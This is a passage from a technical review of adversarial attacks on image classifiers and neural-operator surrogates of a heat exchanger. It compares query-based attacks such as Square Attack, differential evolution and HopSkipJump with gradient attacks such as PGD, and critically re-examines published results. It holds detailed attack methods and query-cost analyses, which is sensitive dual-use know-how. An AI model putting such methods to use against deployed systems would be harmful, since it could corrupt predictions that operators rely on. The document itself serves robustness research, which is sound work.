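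A small search space may also contain no successful attack. Chen and colleagues found a photograph of a bagel on which the 32 by 32 search failed to produce any wrong label. They then targeted the label "grand piano" and enlarged the search grid twice during the attack, to 64 by 64 and then 128 by 128. The attack first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. Without the gradual enlargement, it had not succeeded after 20,000 iterations. This comparison used only one photograph.

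For the heat exchanger, an attacker could build smooth changes to the heat flux from, say, five sine waves. Adding the inlet velocity and temperature gives seven unknowns, so estimating each gradient would take 14 queries. But such a perturbation changes nearly all the flux values, so the attacker would need to be able to alter the whole profile rather than just a few sensors.

### Keeping random changes that help

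Random search skips the gradient altogether. The attacker proposes a change, sends one query, and keeps the change if the loss improves. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, showed that this can take very few queries if the proposals suit the model. Their L-infinity version works as follows:

1. Add vertical stripes one pixel wide, with each colour channel of each stripe randomly raised or lowered by the full budget $\epsilon$.
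2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour channel, set the change to every pixel in the square to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, chosen at random.
3. Query the model and keep the new square only if the attack has come closer to success.
4. Repeat with smaller squares as the search goes on, and stop at the first success.

The first squares cover 5 per cent of the image, or 50 by 50 pixels in a 224 by 224 photograph. Halving that area eight times reduces them to 3 by 3 pixels.

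The attack needs few queries mostly because the changes it tries are square. On ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, it took 73 queries on average. When Andriushchenko and colleagues instead changed the same number of randomly scattered pixels, with independent signs, the average rose to 401. They attribute the difference to the small square filters with which these classifiers scan an image. A filter responds most strongly when the change covers all the pixels it reads, and a square block completely covers more filter positions than any other shape of the same area.

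This advantage may not carry over to the heat exchanger, because its networks have no convolutional filters and its input is a list of 102 numbers, two of which are not positions along the wall. It might carry over to the turbulence U-Net, which does have these filters.

The number of queries random search needs also depends on $d$. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove a convergence bound for a variant of their attack with independent signs, a smooth loss and no perturbation budget. If each square covers a fraction $p$ of the image and the step size is optimal, the bound implies that the number of queries needed to shrink the gradient to a given length grows in proportion to $d/p$. The output dimension does not appear in the bound. The bound describes the worst case, so the attack can be much faster on a particular classifier.

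Random search does not use gradients, so it can also succeed where the gradient is misleading. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked an MNIST classifier that had been trained against L-infinity attacks, using perturbations of L2 norm up to 2. The classifier's accuracy was 59.8 per cent under PGD with 100 restarts and 16.7 per cent under Square Attack with 10,000 queries.

### Differential evolution on the heat exchanger

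Roy and colleagues used differential evolution (DE) to search for both which inputs to change and their new values. Their attack encodes a candidate that changes $k$ inputs as $2k$ numbers, a position and a value for each change. Positions range from 1 to 102 and need not be whole numbers during the search. Values range from −1 to 1 standard deviations from the training average. To test a candidate, the code rounds each position and replaces the reading there with the new value. If two positions round to the same input, the candidate changes fewer than $k$ inputs.

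The search then runs as follows:

1. Create $20 \times 2k = 40k$ candidates, spread evenly over the allowed ranges.
2. For each candidate, pick two others at random, $r_1$ and $r_2$, and form a mutant from them and the best candidate so far: $v = x_{\text{best}} + F(x_{r_1} - x_{r_2})$, with $F$ drawn between 0.5 and 1.
3. Clip the mutant to the allowed ranges, run the network on it, and measure the relative L2 error against the original prediction.
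4. Replace the old candidate if the mutant causes a larger error.
5. Stop after 150 generations, or earlier if the search has stalled.

Differential evolution normally also has a crossover step, which mixes numbers from the mutant and the old candidate. Roy and colleagues set the crossover probability to 1, so every number comes from the mutant.

Suppose $k=1$, $F=0.6$, the best candidate is $(99.2,\ 0.9)$, and the other two are $(70.4,\ -0.3)$ and $(65.4,\ 0.5)$. The mutant's position is $99.2 + 0.6 \times 5 = 102.2$, which the code clips to 102, the position of the last heat-flux value. Its new value is $0.9 - 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.42$, or about 15,235 watts per square metre, at a point where the original flux is close to zero.

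When the candidates are far apart, $r_1 - r_2$ is large and the mutants range widely. As the candidates gather around a good solution, the differences shrink and the search becomes finer. Because of clipping, the first and last positions get tested more often than those just inside them, which could exaggerate how often attacks appear to target the ends of the input list. For S-DeepONet, at least, the preference for the last few flux values is real, because those inputs also have the longest columns in the Jacobian.

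The stopping rule is less clear. Read literally, the published pseudocode ends the search as soon as one generation improves the error by less than 0.01. But Roy and colleagues report that runs typically take 80 to 120 generations for up to five changed inputs, so they probably used a rule that let the search run longer.

Multiplying the population by 150 generations gives the maximum number of evaluations:

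| Changed inputs $k$ | Candidates | Evaluations in 150 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 6,000 |
| 3 | 120 | 18,000 |
| 5 | 200 | 30,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 60,000 |

Their reported times fit these figures, rising from 30 seconds at $k=1$ to five minutes at $k=10$.

At $k=1$, a grid search can replace the evolutionary search. Testing each of the 102 inputs at 58 evenly spaced values takes 5,916 queries, fewer than the 6,000 that DE may use, and finds the best input unless the error has a very narrow peak. If the error is largest at one end of the allowed range, 204 queries are enough, two per input. At $k=3$, testing only the two extreme values of each input for every set of three inputs would take about 1.4 million queries, compared with 18,000 for DE.

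DE's evaluation count depends on $k$, because Roy and colleagues tied the population size to it, but not on $d$. A larger input still spreads the candidates more thinly. Forty candidates give one for every two or three positions at the start of a search over 102 inputs, but only one for every 3,763 over the 150,528 values of a photograph. The same 6,000 evaluations might therefore miss the photograph's most sensitive input.

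The attack can end with a polishing step, which keeps the positions fixed and adjusts the values for up to 50 iterations of L-BFGS-B. This optimiser keeps the values within upper and lower limits but uses gradients, so the "gradient-free" attack is not entirely gradient-free when it includes polishing. Roy and colleagues do not state how they obtained the gradients. A query-only attacker could estimate each gradient with $k+1$ queries by slightly changing each of the $k$ values in turn. At $k=10$, 50 gradients would take 550 queries, plus a few more to choose the step lengths, which is far fewer than 60,000.

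### Following the boundary when the model returns only a decision

If the heat exchanger's operators saw only an alarm that is on or off, most small changes to the input would not change the alarm, so an attacker could not tell from a query whether the change had helped. Decision-based attacks therefore start from an input that already produces the wrong decision, however different it is from the original, and move it closer to the original.

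The Boundary Attack of 2018 searches for a perturbation with a random walk. It takes a random step along the boundary between the model's correct and wrong decisions, then a step towards the original input, and keeps the result if the decision is still wrong. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the attack's very high query counts to this unguided choice of direction.

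HopSkipJump estimates a direction first:

1. Search between the original input and the wrongly classified one, halving the interval each time, until the point lies almost on the boundary. Ten queries locate it to about a thousandth of the distance.
2. Take small steps from that point in many random directions and query each result.
3. Average the directions, counting those that give the wrong decision as positive and the rest as negative. The average points roughly at right angles to the boundary, into the region of wrong decisions.
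4. Move in that direction, then return to step 1.

Each query in step 2 returns one bit, the sign of the slope, instead of the slope itself. On a flat boundary, the attacker therefore needs $\pi/2$, or about 1.57, times as many directions to reach the same cosine. The number of directions still grows in proportion to $d$. Most of the extra effort comes from finding the boundary again after each move and from boundaries that curve.

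Ilyas and colleagues needed far more queries because they did not work at the boundary. They replaced the missing score with a measure of how highly the target label ranks across 50 slightly noisy copies of the input. Each NES gradient estimate used 50 points, and each point took 50 queries, so one gradient took 2,500 queries.

Later attacks measure the distance to the boundary along a chosen direction and try to shorten it. SignOpt, as Liu and colleagues describe it, tests about 200 random changes to the direction and records only whether each brings the boundary closer. RayS considers only directions in which every input moves by the same amount, up or down. It reverses the movement of each half of the inputs in turn, then each quarter, each eighth and so on, and keeps each reversal that shortens the distance. Five levels of division take 62 tests, whatever the input size. Continuing down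 to single inputs would take 254 tests for the heat exchanger but over 300,000 for a photograph, and each test takes at least one query.

Working through blocks is far better than guessing all the signs at once. Liu and colleagues calculate how many random guesses are needed for an even chance that one reaches a cosine of 0.1 with the gradient of a CIFAR-10 classifier, where $d = 3{,}072$. Their formula gives about $1.5 \times 10^{13}$, although the paper prints it as $1.5^{13}$, which is about 195. They state the underlying theorem for every gradient, but it cannot hold for all of them. If the loss depends on a single input value, every list of signs has a cosine of about 0.018 or −0.018, so no number of guesses will reach 0.1.

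### Query counts on image classifiers

The table gives early results on Inception-v3. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured the results in the last three rows. Bandits estimates the gradient and reuses information from earlier steps and nearby pixels, while SignHunter searches block by block for the signs of the gradient's components.

| Attack | Goal | What the attacker sees | Success (%) | Queries |
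|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Any wrong label | All scores | 88.9 | Up to 384,000 |
| NES | Chosen label | All scores | 99.2 | 11,550 (median) |
| NES | Chosen label | Top score only | 93.6 | 49,624 (median) |
| NES | Chosen label | Top label only | 90 | 2.7 million (median) |
| Bandits | Any wrong label | All scores | 96.6 | 957 (mean) |
| SignHunter | Any wrong label | All scores | 99.0 | 471 (mean) |
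| Square Attack | Any wrong label | All scores | 99.7 | 197 (mean) |

Reaching a chosen label is harder than reaching any wrong one, so the NES and Square Attack rows show results for different tasks. ZOO was also designed to keep perturbations small, while the other attacks only had to stay within an L-infinity budget.

Averages over successful attacks can also be misleading. In an L2 test on the same classifier, the SimBA attack averaged 651 queries and Square Attack averaged 1,100. But SimBA failed on 35.5 per cent of the photographs and Square Attack on 7.1 per cent, so only Square Attack's average included many of the hard cases. On photographs where every attack in the comparison succeeded, SimBA averaged 647 queries and Square Attack averaged 352.

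By 2025, Square Attack was still the usual standard for attackers who see all the scores and have no substitute model. Reza and colleagues describe it as the state of the art for L2 budgets, but say it becomes inefficient and often fails when the budget is small. Work on label-only attacks has moved to much tighter query limits. Liu and colleagues designed their 2026 attack for budgets of fewer than 100 queries. It chooses its first direction from the mix of coarse and fine detail in the original image, which takes no queries, and then flips signs in blocks that follow that pattern.

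Square Attack needed 197 queries with 268,203 inputs, while Roy and colleagues allowed DE up to 60,000 with 102 inputs. This gap is weaker evidence that fields are harder to attack than the input sizes alone suggest, because the two methods stop under different conditions. Square Attack stops at the first wrong label, which even a poor search direction can produce if the classifier was already close to changing its answer. DE keeps looking for a larger error after it has passed the 30 per cent threshold. An engineer who only wanted to know whether a permitted change could exceed the threshold could stop DE at the first success. On S-DeepONet with one changed input, the average error in Roy and colleagues' convergence runs passed 30 per cent within about 35 generations, or 1,400 evaluations.

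## Does a large output help an attacker who can only query?

A large output helps a query-only attacker if the model returns all of it. The methods in the previous section reduce each returned field to a single loss value. An attacker who stores the whole field can use the same queries to estimate the Jacobian, then compare many objectives and perturbations without querying the model again.

### One query gives one column of the Jacobian

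The attacker raises input $i$ by a small amount $h$ and subtracts the original output:

$$\frac{f(x+he_i)-f(x)}{h} \approx Je_i .$$

The right-hand side is column $i$ of the Jacobian. One query for the original input and one for each nudge give the whole Jacobian in $d+1$ queries. For the heat exchanger that is 103 queries, or about 0.2 seconds at 2 milliseconds each, and the count would be the same if the mesh had a million points. Nudging every input both ways takes $2d$ queries if the model returns all its outputs together. Baydin and colleagues give $2md$ because they count each of the $m$ outputs separately.

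The small network worked by hand earlier returns $(10, 8, 2)$ for the input $(1, 2)$. With $h = 0.01$, two more queries give:

| Query | Output | Change divided by 0.01 | True column |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.01, 2) | (10.0402, 8.08, 1.9602) | (4.02, 8.00, −3.98) | (4, 8, −4) |
| (1, 2.01) | (10.0802, 8.04, 2.0402) | (8.02, 4.00, 4.02) | (8, 4, 4) |

The output errors in that example were $(1, 2, -1)$. Taking the dot product of each estimated column with these errors gives the exact gradient, $(24.00, 12.00)$. If the attacker had recorded only the loss, the same three queries would have given $(24.48, 12.48)$. An attacker who instead wants to lower the third output can see from the last entry of each column that the first input should rise and the second should fall.

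The table also avoids the zero gradient that L1 has at the unperturbed input. Power iteration on the estimated columns needs no further queries. It shows that moving both inputs in the same direction amplifies the change about 12 times, compared with 6.9 times for moving them in opposite directions.

### Predicting combinations without testing them

Testing every combination of three heat-exchanger inputs, with each input at either of its two extreme values, would take about 1.4 million queries. If the model returns the full field, 205 queries are enough to predict all the results. The attacker sets each input in turn to each of its extremes, stores the change in the field, and adds these changes to predict the effect of a combination. The length of the sum depends only on the lengths of the changes and the dot products between pairs of them, so once these are computed, each prediction takes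 a few additions. The attacker can then test the most promising combinations with a few hundred more queries.

These predictions ignore interactions between inputs, so they may rank some combinations wrongly. But an attacker who sees only the size of each error can't make these predictions, because sizes alone don't show whether two changes reinforce or cancel each other.

### PGD without a backward pass

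If the attacker measures the table again at every step, 100 steps of PGD take $100 \times 103 = 10{,}300$ queries. This is within the range of the differential evolution attack by Roy and colleagues, which may use 6,000 queries when it changes one input and 60,000 when it changes ten. At 2 milliseconds per query, PGD would take about 21 seconds, or less if the attacker sends the 102 nudges in each step as a batch. Once the attacker has chosen three inputs to change, each step needs only four queries.

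In *Can We Formally Verify Neural PDE Surrogates?*, Baheri and Laguna Peralta (2026) ran finite-difference ascent, with ten random starts of 100 steps each, on ten small Fourier neural operators that predict a chemical's concentration on 8 to 32 grid points. On the four networks with a nonlinear layer, the search always found an input that led to a negative concentration, which is physically impossible. Z3, a solver that can prove statements about every permitted input, found such an input for one of the four and ran out of time on the other three. Z3 did better when searching for inputs that made the network wrongly create mass, finding the worst violation on seven of the ten networks. The networks have at most 117 parameters, so these results give little evidence of how well the search works on a large model.

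### When the model returns less than the field

If the model returns one score, 103 queries give only the gradient of that score. If it returned five pressure readings, the same queries would give five rows of the Jacobian, enough to attack those readings but not the rest of the field. For the digit classifier, 785 queries would give the gradient of every class score if the attacker could see all ten scores. If the attacker sees only the label, small changes to the input usually leave it unchanged, so the attacker has to follow the decision boundary instead.

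### Why fewer queries can miss the worst weakness

A query-only attacker can find $Jv$ by nudging the input along a direction $v$. *Transpose-free linear algebra* (Halikias, Hochstenbach and Townsend, 2026) points out that no similar difference formula gives $J^{\top}g$. An attacker with the weights gets $J^{\top}g$ from one backward pass, but a query-only attacker has to measure every column of $J$ and then multiply $J^{\top}$ by $g$.

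Halikias and colleagues prove that, in general, an attacker must nudge the input along at least $d$ directions to determine $J$. With fewer, some direction $v$ is perpendicular to all those tried, and $J$ could respond arbitrarily strongly to $v$ without changing any of the answers. For example, after nudging 101 of the heat exchanger's 102 inputs one at a time, the attacker still knows nothing about the effect of the last one.

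This problem remains even when the output is simple. Suppose only one of the 15,908 outputs responds to the inputs at all. That response still has 102 unknown numbers, and each query gives one equation for them. Halikias and colleagues use this example to prove that even approximating a low-rank table can take as many queries as it has columns. They state the result for tables at least as wide as they are tall, but the example works for any shape. An attacker with the weights could recover this table with one forward-mode sweep, to find the output that responds, and one backward pass from that output. *Operator learning without the adjoint* (2024) finds that a $d \times d$ table of rank $k$ takes $k$ products in each direction, while even $d-1$ products in the forward direction alone leave it undetermined.

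Some properties of the Jacobian take fewer queries to estimate. If $v$ is a random normal direction, the squared length of $Jv$ equals, on average, the sum of the squared entries of $J$. Nudging the input in fifty such directions gives an estimate of the square root of that sum with a typical error of at most about 10 per cent, whatever the values of $d$ and $m$. This estimate measures how sensitive the model is overall but doesn't identify which inputs are responsible. *JaRS* (2026), a method for locating memorised regions in the images that diffusion models produce, needs only the sum of each Jacobian row within each channel, so it nudges a whole channel at once and takes two forward passes per channel.

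### Methods built for vector outputs

Researchers in optimisation have long used the fact that a vector of outputs is more informative than its sum of squares. Cartis and Roberts (2017), in *A Derivative-Free Gauss-Newton Method*, minimise half the sum of squares of a list of residuals $r(x)$ when no derivatives are available. For an attacker who wants the model to return a false field $y^{*}$, the residuals are $f(x+\delta)-y^{*}$. The method works as follows:

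1. Query $d+1$ points and fit a linear model of every residual, $r(x+s) \approx r(x)+Js$.
2. Square this to get a model of the loss, with gradient $J^{\top}r$ and curvature $J^{\top}J$.
3. Find the step that minimises the modelled loss within a trust region, a ball around the current input where the linear model should be accurate.
4. Query the new point. Accept it if the loss fell by enough of the predicted amount, and otherwise improve the set of points or shrink the region.
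5. Replace one old point with the new one and fit the model again.

Most steps therefore take one query instead of 103. A run of 100 steps on the heat exchanger would take about 200 queries, plus any needed to replace badly placed points. The points must be close to the current input and lie in sufficiently different directions from it. *Scalable Derivative-Free Optimization for Nonlinear Least-Squares Problems* (2020) sets the same condition for an accurate model.

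A large output saves the most queries when the attacker estimates curvature. Fitting a full quadratic model to a single loss value takes $(d+1)(d+2)/2$ queries, or 5,356 for the heat exchanger, whereas the stored fields from 103 queries give an approximate curvature.

An untargeted attack maximises the sum of squares instead. The linear model is just as accurate, but the best step always lies at the edge of the trust region. The convergence proofs by Cartis and Roberts also no longer apply. None of these optimisation papers tests an attack on a neural operator.

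### How concentrated is the sensitivity?

The column lengths $s_1, \dots, s_d$ show how strongly the field responds to each input. Roy and colleagues summarise them with the effective perturbation dimension:

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i s_i\right)^2}{\sum_i s_i^2} .$$

If only one column is non-zero, $d_{\text{eff}}$ is 1. If two columns have equal length and the rest are zero, it is 2, and 102 columns of equal length give 102. Columns of lengths 3, 1, 1 and 1 give $36/12 = 3$.

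A low value means that changing one input can do much of the damage of changing them all. Let $s_{\max}$ be the longest column and $\lVert s\rVert$ the square root of $\sum_i s_i^2$. To first order, changing the most sensitive input by $\epsilon$ moves the output by $\epsilon s_{\max}$. Changing every input by $\epsilon$ moves it by $\epsilon\lVert s\rVert$, provided the columns are at right angles to one another. No column is longer than $s_{\max}$, so

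$$\sum_i s_i^2 \le s_{\max}\sum_i s_i .$$

Dividing both sides by $\lVert s\rVert\sum_i s_i$ gives

$$\frac{s_{\max}}{\lVert s\rVert} \ge \frac{\lVert s\rVert}{\sum_i s_i} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}} .$$

For the lengths 3, 1, 1 and 1, the bound is 0.58 and the true share is 0.87.

Even small departures from the right-angle assumption can matter. Roy and colleagues report an average cosine below 0.05 between pairs of columns. If 102 columns of equal length all had pairwise cosines of 0.05, changing every input together would move the output 2.5 times as far as the formula gives, and the share due to one input would be correspondingly smaller.

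### Why concentration alone does not predict damage

Concentration measures how few inputs an attacker needs but not how far the output moves, so Roy and colleagues multiply the share by a magnitude, $\epsilon\lVert s\rVert/\lVert f(x)\rVert$. They measured $d_{\text{eff}}$ and the mean column length on 50 test cases. The fifth column of the table below is calculated from these two figures as $102 \times \text{mean}/\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}$. The success rates are for differential evolution at the 30 per cent threshold.

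| Network | $d_{\text{eff}}$ | $1/\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}$ | Mean column length (×10⁻³) | Implied $\lVert s\rVert$ (×10⁻³) | Success, one input (%) | Success, three inputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POD-DeepONet | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.3 | 30 | 24.5 | 25.2 |
| S-DeepONet | 4.35 | 0.48 | 0.8 | 39 | 17.1 | 94.5 |
| NOMAD | 31.3 | 0.18 | 2.2 | 40 | 8.6 | 22.6 |
| MIMONet | 31.9 | 0.18 | 2.3 | 42 | 9.4 | 13.1 |

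POD-DeepONet is the easiest of the four networks to attack through a single input. Roy and colleagues argue that it is hard to damage despite its extreme concentration because its columns are so short on average, but that average divides by 102 even when only one column matters. The theory uses $\lVert s\rVert$ instead, which differs by less than half between the networks, while the average differs by a factor of almost eight. Multiplying $\lVert s\rVert$ by $1/\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}$ gives a minimum length for the longest column of about 30, 19, 7.2 and 7.4, in the order of the table. The success rates with one changed input follow the same order. PGD should also find that input easily, but it rarely succeeded on POD-DeepONet, and the next section discusses this conflict.

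The difference appears when the attacker may change more inputs. S-DeepONet has several sensitive inputs that the attacker can combine. POD-DeepONet has only one, because its heat-flux columns have lengths around $10^{-12}$ and the heat flux has almost no effect on its output. Allowing ten changes raises the attack's success rate against POD-DeepONet only to 29.6 per cent.

The lengths are useful only for comparing networks, because they probably include a scaling factor that Roy and colleagues do not state. If the field's 15,908 values are scaled to between −1 and 1 and have a typical size of 0.5, the field has a length of about 63. A column of length 0.03 would then change the field by 0.05 per cent for each standard deviation the input moves, yet attacks that moved an input by at most three standard deviations caused errors of over 30 per cent. Comparing the networks assumes that the scaling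 factor is the same for all four.

### What a low-rank output can limit

POD-DeepONet builds each output variable as a weighted sum of 32 fixed patterns. Roy and colleagues credit this low-rank output with capping the network's error at about 37 per cent. The patterns do restrict the kind of error an attacker can cause, since a spike at one mesh point is possible only if the patterns can combine to form one.

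The patterns that POD-DeepONet combines to form its output field do not limit how much an attack can change that field. The patterns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so changing the weights on them by a total length of 10 changes the field by a length of 10. The bound that Roy and colleagues prove depends on how sensitive these weights are to the input and does not include the number of patterns. MIMONet has no such patterns, yet its largest error was almost the same as POD-DeepONet's, at 38.3 per cent. POD-DeepONet's error is more likely capped because only one input matters and the attacker must keep it within one standard deviation of its average. A designer who wanted a guaranteed cap could limit the weights, for example to the range they take in the training data.

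### Rounding and noise

If the nudge $h$ is too large, curvature distorts the estimated column, and if it is too small, errors in the output swamp the difference. Suppose each output has an error of up to $\eta$ and a second derivative of at most $M$. The error in the estimated derivative is then at most

$$\frac{hM}{2} + \frac{2\eta}{h},$$

which is smallest at $h = 2\sqrt{\eta/M}$. For $M = 1$ this gives:

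| Output error $\eta$ | Best nudge | Largest error in the derivative |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-16}$ (double precision) | $2\times10^{-8}$ | $2\times10^{-8}$ |
| $6\times10^{-8}$ (single precision) | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 0.0005 (rounded to three decimals) | 0.045 | 0.045 |

A nudge of $10^{-8}$ is typical in numerical software, but it would fail on most neural networks, which usually run in single precision. At that precision, adding $10^{-8}$ to 1 gives exactly 1, so the estimated column would be zero. *JaRS* uses 0.003. In *On the Numerical Performance of Derivative-Free Optimization Methods Based on Finite-Difference Approximations* (2021), Shi, Xuan and colleagues warn that nudges chosen for rounding error alone can fail outright on noisy functions, and they set the nudge from the noise level instead. Another remedy, in *Improving the Flexibility and Robustness of Model-Based Derivative-Free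 Optimization Solvers* (2018), is to fit the linear model to more than $d+1$ points by regression. Shi and colleagues found that the solver from that paper performed about as well on noisy least-squares problems as an older method with finite differences.

A large output can make the column lengths less reliable when there is random noise. If each output has noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 and the nudge is 0.05, each estimated derivative is off by about 0.028. Over 15,908 outputs, these errors make an input with no effect appear to have a column length of 3.6. Noise therefore pushes $d_{\text{eff}}$ towards 102. Measuring each column twice and multiplying the two estimates entry by entry removes this bias, because independent errors cancel on average.

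### Large moves and large inputs

The table describes the model only near the input where the attacker measured it. Baheri and Laguna Peralta show that a Fourier neural operator with ReLU layers, which replace negative values with zero, is piecewise linear. Within one piece, finite differences give the Jacobian exactly, apart from rounding. A change of one standard deviation may cross many pieces, but Roy and colleagues report that linear predictions were off by less than 8 per cent for changes of that size. If that accuracy holds, an attacker could use one table for most of an attack on the heat exchanger.

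A large input is a more serious obstacle. Measuring the effect of each input value separately takes 150,529 queries for an ImageNet photograph, 6.3 million for a Cityscapes scene and 471 million for the weather model GraphCast. At one second per query, the GraphCast measurements would take 15 years. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026), which attacks software that reads text from images, calls nudging every pixel prohibitive for a full-resolution page and uses random directions instead.

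The earlier shortcut for Jacobians with mostly zero entries also works with queries. If each pixel of a street scene influenced only the 21 by 21 patch of class scores around it, the attacker could change pixels 21 apart in the same query, because their effects would not overlap. Estimating the whole Jacobian would then take 1,324 queries instead of 6.3 million. The shortcut requires the model to return the full map of scores.

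## Which kind of attack won when both were run on the same simulation surrogates?

Differential evolution (DE) beat PGD in 12 of the 16 comparisons that Roy and colleagues ran on their four heat-exchanger networks, by a large margin on two of the networks. PGD won three and tied one. Several details suggest that PGD lost because of how the researchers set it up, not because gradients work poorly for a field of 15,908 values.

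### The results

Each attack could change up to $k$ of the 102 inputs and succeeded if the predicted field changed by more than 30 per cent. PGD took 100 steps of 0.01 standard deviations, with random restarts. DE, which Roy and colleagues adapted from an attack that changes a single pixel of a photograph, ran for up to 150 generations. As a control, they tried 50 random changes per test case within the same limits.

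| Network | $k$ | DE success (%) | PGD success (%) | PGD mean error (%) | Random success (%) | Random mean error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 1 | 12 | 0 | 15.5 | 0.3 | 6.2 |
| | 3 | 16 | 10 | 22.2 | 0.3 | 11.6 |
| | 5 | 30 | 10 | 23.9 | 0.3 | 14.1 |
| | 10 | 36 | 36 | 28.8 | 0.6 | 17.6 |
| NOMAD | 1 | 12 | 16 | 22.4 | 0 | 6.2 |
| | 3 | 22 | 30 | 26.5 | 0 | 12.0 |
| | 5 | 50 | 44 | 30.0 | 0.6 | 14.7 |
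| | 10 | 66 | 82 | 37.9 | 1.6 | 19.0 |
| POD-DeepONet | 1 | 34 | 6 | 3.3 | 0.6 | 4.9 |
| | 3 | 34 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 11.5 |
| | 5 | 34 | 6 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 14.6 |
| | 10 | 34 | 6 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 18.1 |
| S-DeepONet | 1 | 26 | 8 | 19.2 | 0.3 | 11.2 |
| | 3 | 94 | 6 | 21.7 | 1.0 | 16.3 |
| | 5 | 100 | 22 | 25.2 | 3.9 | 18.8 |
| | 10 | 100 | 44 | 30.0 | 8.7 | 22.9 |

The random control covers all 310 test cases, but the head-to-head between DE and PGD seems to have used only 50, since their success rates are all multiples of 2 per cent. With one changed input, DE's success rate on POD-DeepONet was 34 per cent in the head-to-head but 24.5 per cent on the full test set. A rate of 34 per cent in 50 cases is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 22 to 48 per cent. At $k=3$, the gap on S-DeepONet (47 successes for DE and 3 for PGD) is too large to be due to chance, but the gap on MIMONet (8 against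 5) could easily be.

The sample size is also unclear for the main DE results. Roy and colleagues give a confidence interval of 27.2 to 46.0 per cent for MIMONet at $k=10$, which fits about 97 cases. With 310 cases, the interval would run from 31 to 42 per cent. No whole number of successes out of 310 gives the 29.6 per cent they report for POD-DeepONet at $k=10$.

PGD did best on NOMAD at $k=10$, with 41 successes to DE's 33. If both attacks ran on the same cases under the same limits, DE missed a successful perturbation in at least eight of them, despite up to 60,000 evaluations per case. On MIMONet, DE's 20-point lead at $k=5$ disappeared at $k=10$. It makes sense for PGD to catch up as $k$ grows, because DE must search over 20 numbers at $k=10$, whereas one gradient gives a direction for every input at once.

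### The time each attack took

PGD took about 4 to 5 seconds per attack on three of the networks and 52 seconds on S-DeepONet. DE took 30 seconds at $k=1$ and five minutes at $k=10$. At $k=10$, PGD was about six times faster on S-DeepONet and 60 to 80 times faster on the other three networks. DE was faster only on S-DeepONet at $k=1$. Roy and colleagues call the two attacks comparable in running time, which is roughly true for S-DeepONet but not for the other networks.

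The two attacks also used very different amounts of computation. At $k=3$, DE may use 18,000 forward passes. A 100-step PGD run uses 200 passes, counting both forward and backward passes, so 90 PGD runs would use as many passes as DE. Roy and colleagues do not report how many restarts PGD had.

### The case for DE

The best argument for DE is that it can swap one input for another in a single mutation, while PGD with a sparse budget tends to get stuck on the inputs it starts with.

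Work on image classifiers supports this argument. In *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019), the $k$-sparse version of PGD succeeded on 39.3 per cent of images when it could change 100 pixels. SparseFool, another gradient attack, succeeded on 49.4 per cent, and a search that used only the classifier's output succeeded on 64.0 per cent. *Sparse-RS* (2020) reports that its random search had a higher success rate than the best white-box attacks of the time, on both standard and robust classifiers. These classifiers return only a few scores, so a query-only search can win under a sparse budget even when the model's output is small.

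The advantage of query-only attacks depends on having enough queries. Zhong and Liu found that Sparse-RS, which beat their improved gradient attack on some classifiers, became much weaker with fewer than 100 iterations.

Roy and colleagues give more weight to poor gradients. They argue that POD-DeepONet's low-rank output makes its gradients nearly flat, and that S-DeepONet's recurrent layer slows the backward pass. They attribute PGD's good results on NOMAD to that model's smoother response to its inputs. The recurrent layer does explain why PGD took 52 seconds on S-DeepONet, but computing a gradient slowly doesn't make it incorrect, and PGD completed its 100 steps on that model too.

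### A straight line predicts DE's results on POD-DeepONet

POD-DeepONet responds almost entirely to one input, either the inlet velocity or the inlet temperature. Both are uniformly distributed in the simulations, so they range from about −1.73 to 1.73 standard deviations from the average. DE may replace a reading with any value between −1 and 1 standard deviations. If the change in the field is proportional to the change in the input, the best attack moves the reading to the farther end of the permitted range, which is 1 to 2.73 standard deviations away. Dividing the largest error on this network, 37.0 per cent, by the largest distance, 2.73, gives a slope of 13.5 per cent per standard deviation.

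That one number predicts the success rate at every threshold:

| Threshold | Predicted success (%) | DE's success, all values of $k$ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 100 |
| 20% | 72 | 71.3–73.6 |
| 30% | 30 | 24.5–29.6 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 |

A linear response is the easiest case for a gradient attack because the gradient points in the same direction everywhere. It also fits the earlier finding that linear predictions were off by less than 8 per cent.

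Roy and colleagues' explanations for PGD's failure also conflict with how they built POD-DeepONet. They blame "discrete basis selection", but the network always combines the same 32 stored patterns for each output variable, so no discrete selection takes place. They also say its gradients are piecewise constant, as expected from a network with ReLU layers, but a constant gradient need not be zero. Combining the patterns cannot flatten the gradient either, because any change in the patterns' weights produces an output change of the same size.

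The short columns of the Jacobian do not explain the failure, because signed PGD steps do not depend on the size of the gradient. If the scaled field has a length of about 63, as estimated earlier, a slope of 13.5 per cent implies a sensitive column about 280 times as long as the reported figures suggest. Roy and colleagues may have averaged over the outputs instead of summing, which would shorten every column by a factor of $\sqrt{15{,}908}$, or 126. A smaller field than estimated could explain the remaining difference.

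PGD's errors on this network suggest that it hardly moved the sensitive input. Its mean error at $k=3$ was 1.8 per cent, which corresponds to a shift of 0.13 standard deviations. A hundred signed steps in the right direction would have moved the input by a full standard deviation and caused an error of 13.5 per cent. At $k=1$, PGD succeeded on three of the 50 cases, so its error on the other 47 averaged at most 1.6 per cent.

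A white-box attacker could find the sensitive input from this network's Jacobian, as Roy and colleagues did, and then test both ends of that input's range. Without the Jacobian, four queries would be enough to test both ends of the velocity and temperature ranges. Every successful single-input attack on POD-DeepONet, MIMONet and NOMAD changed one of these two readings, so those four queries would probably match most of what DE found with up to 6,000 queries.

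### Why PGD may have failed on S-DeepONet

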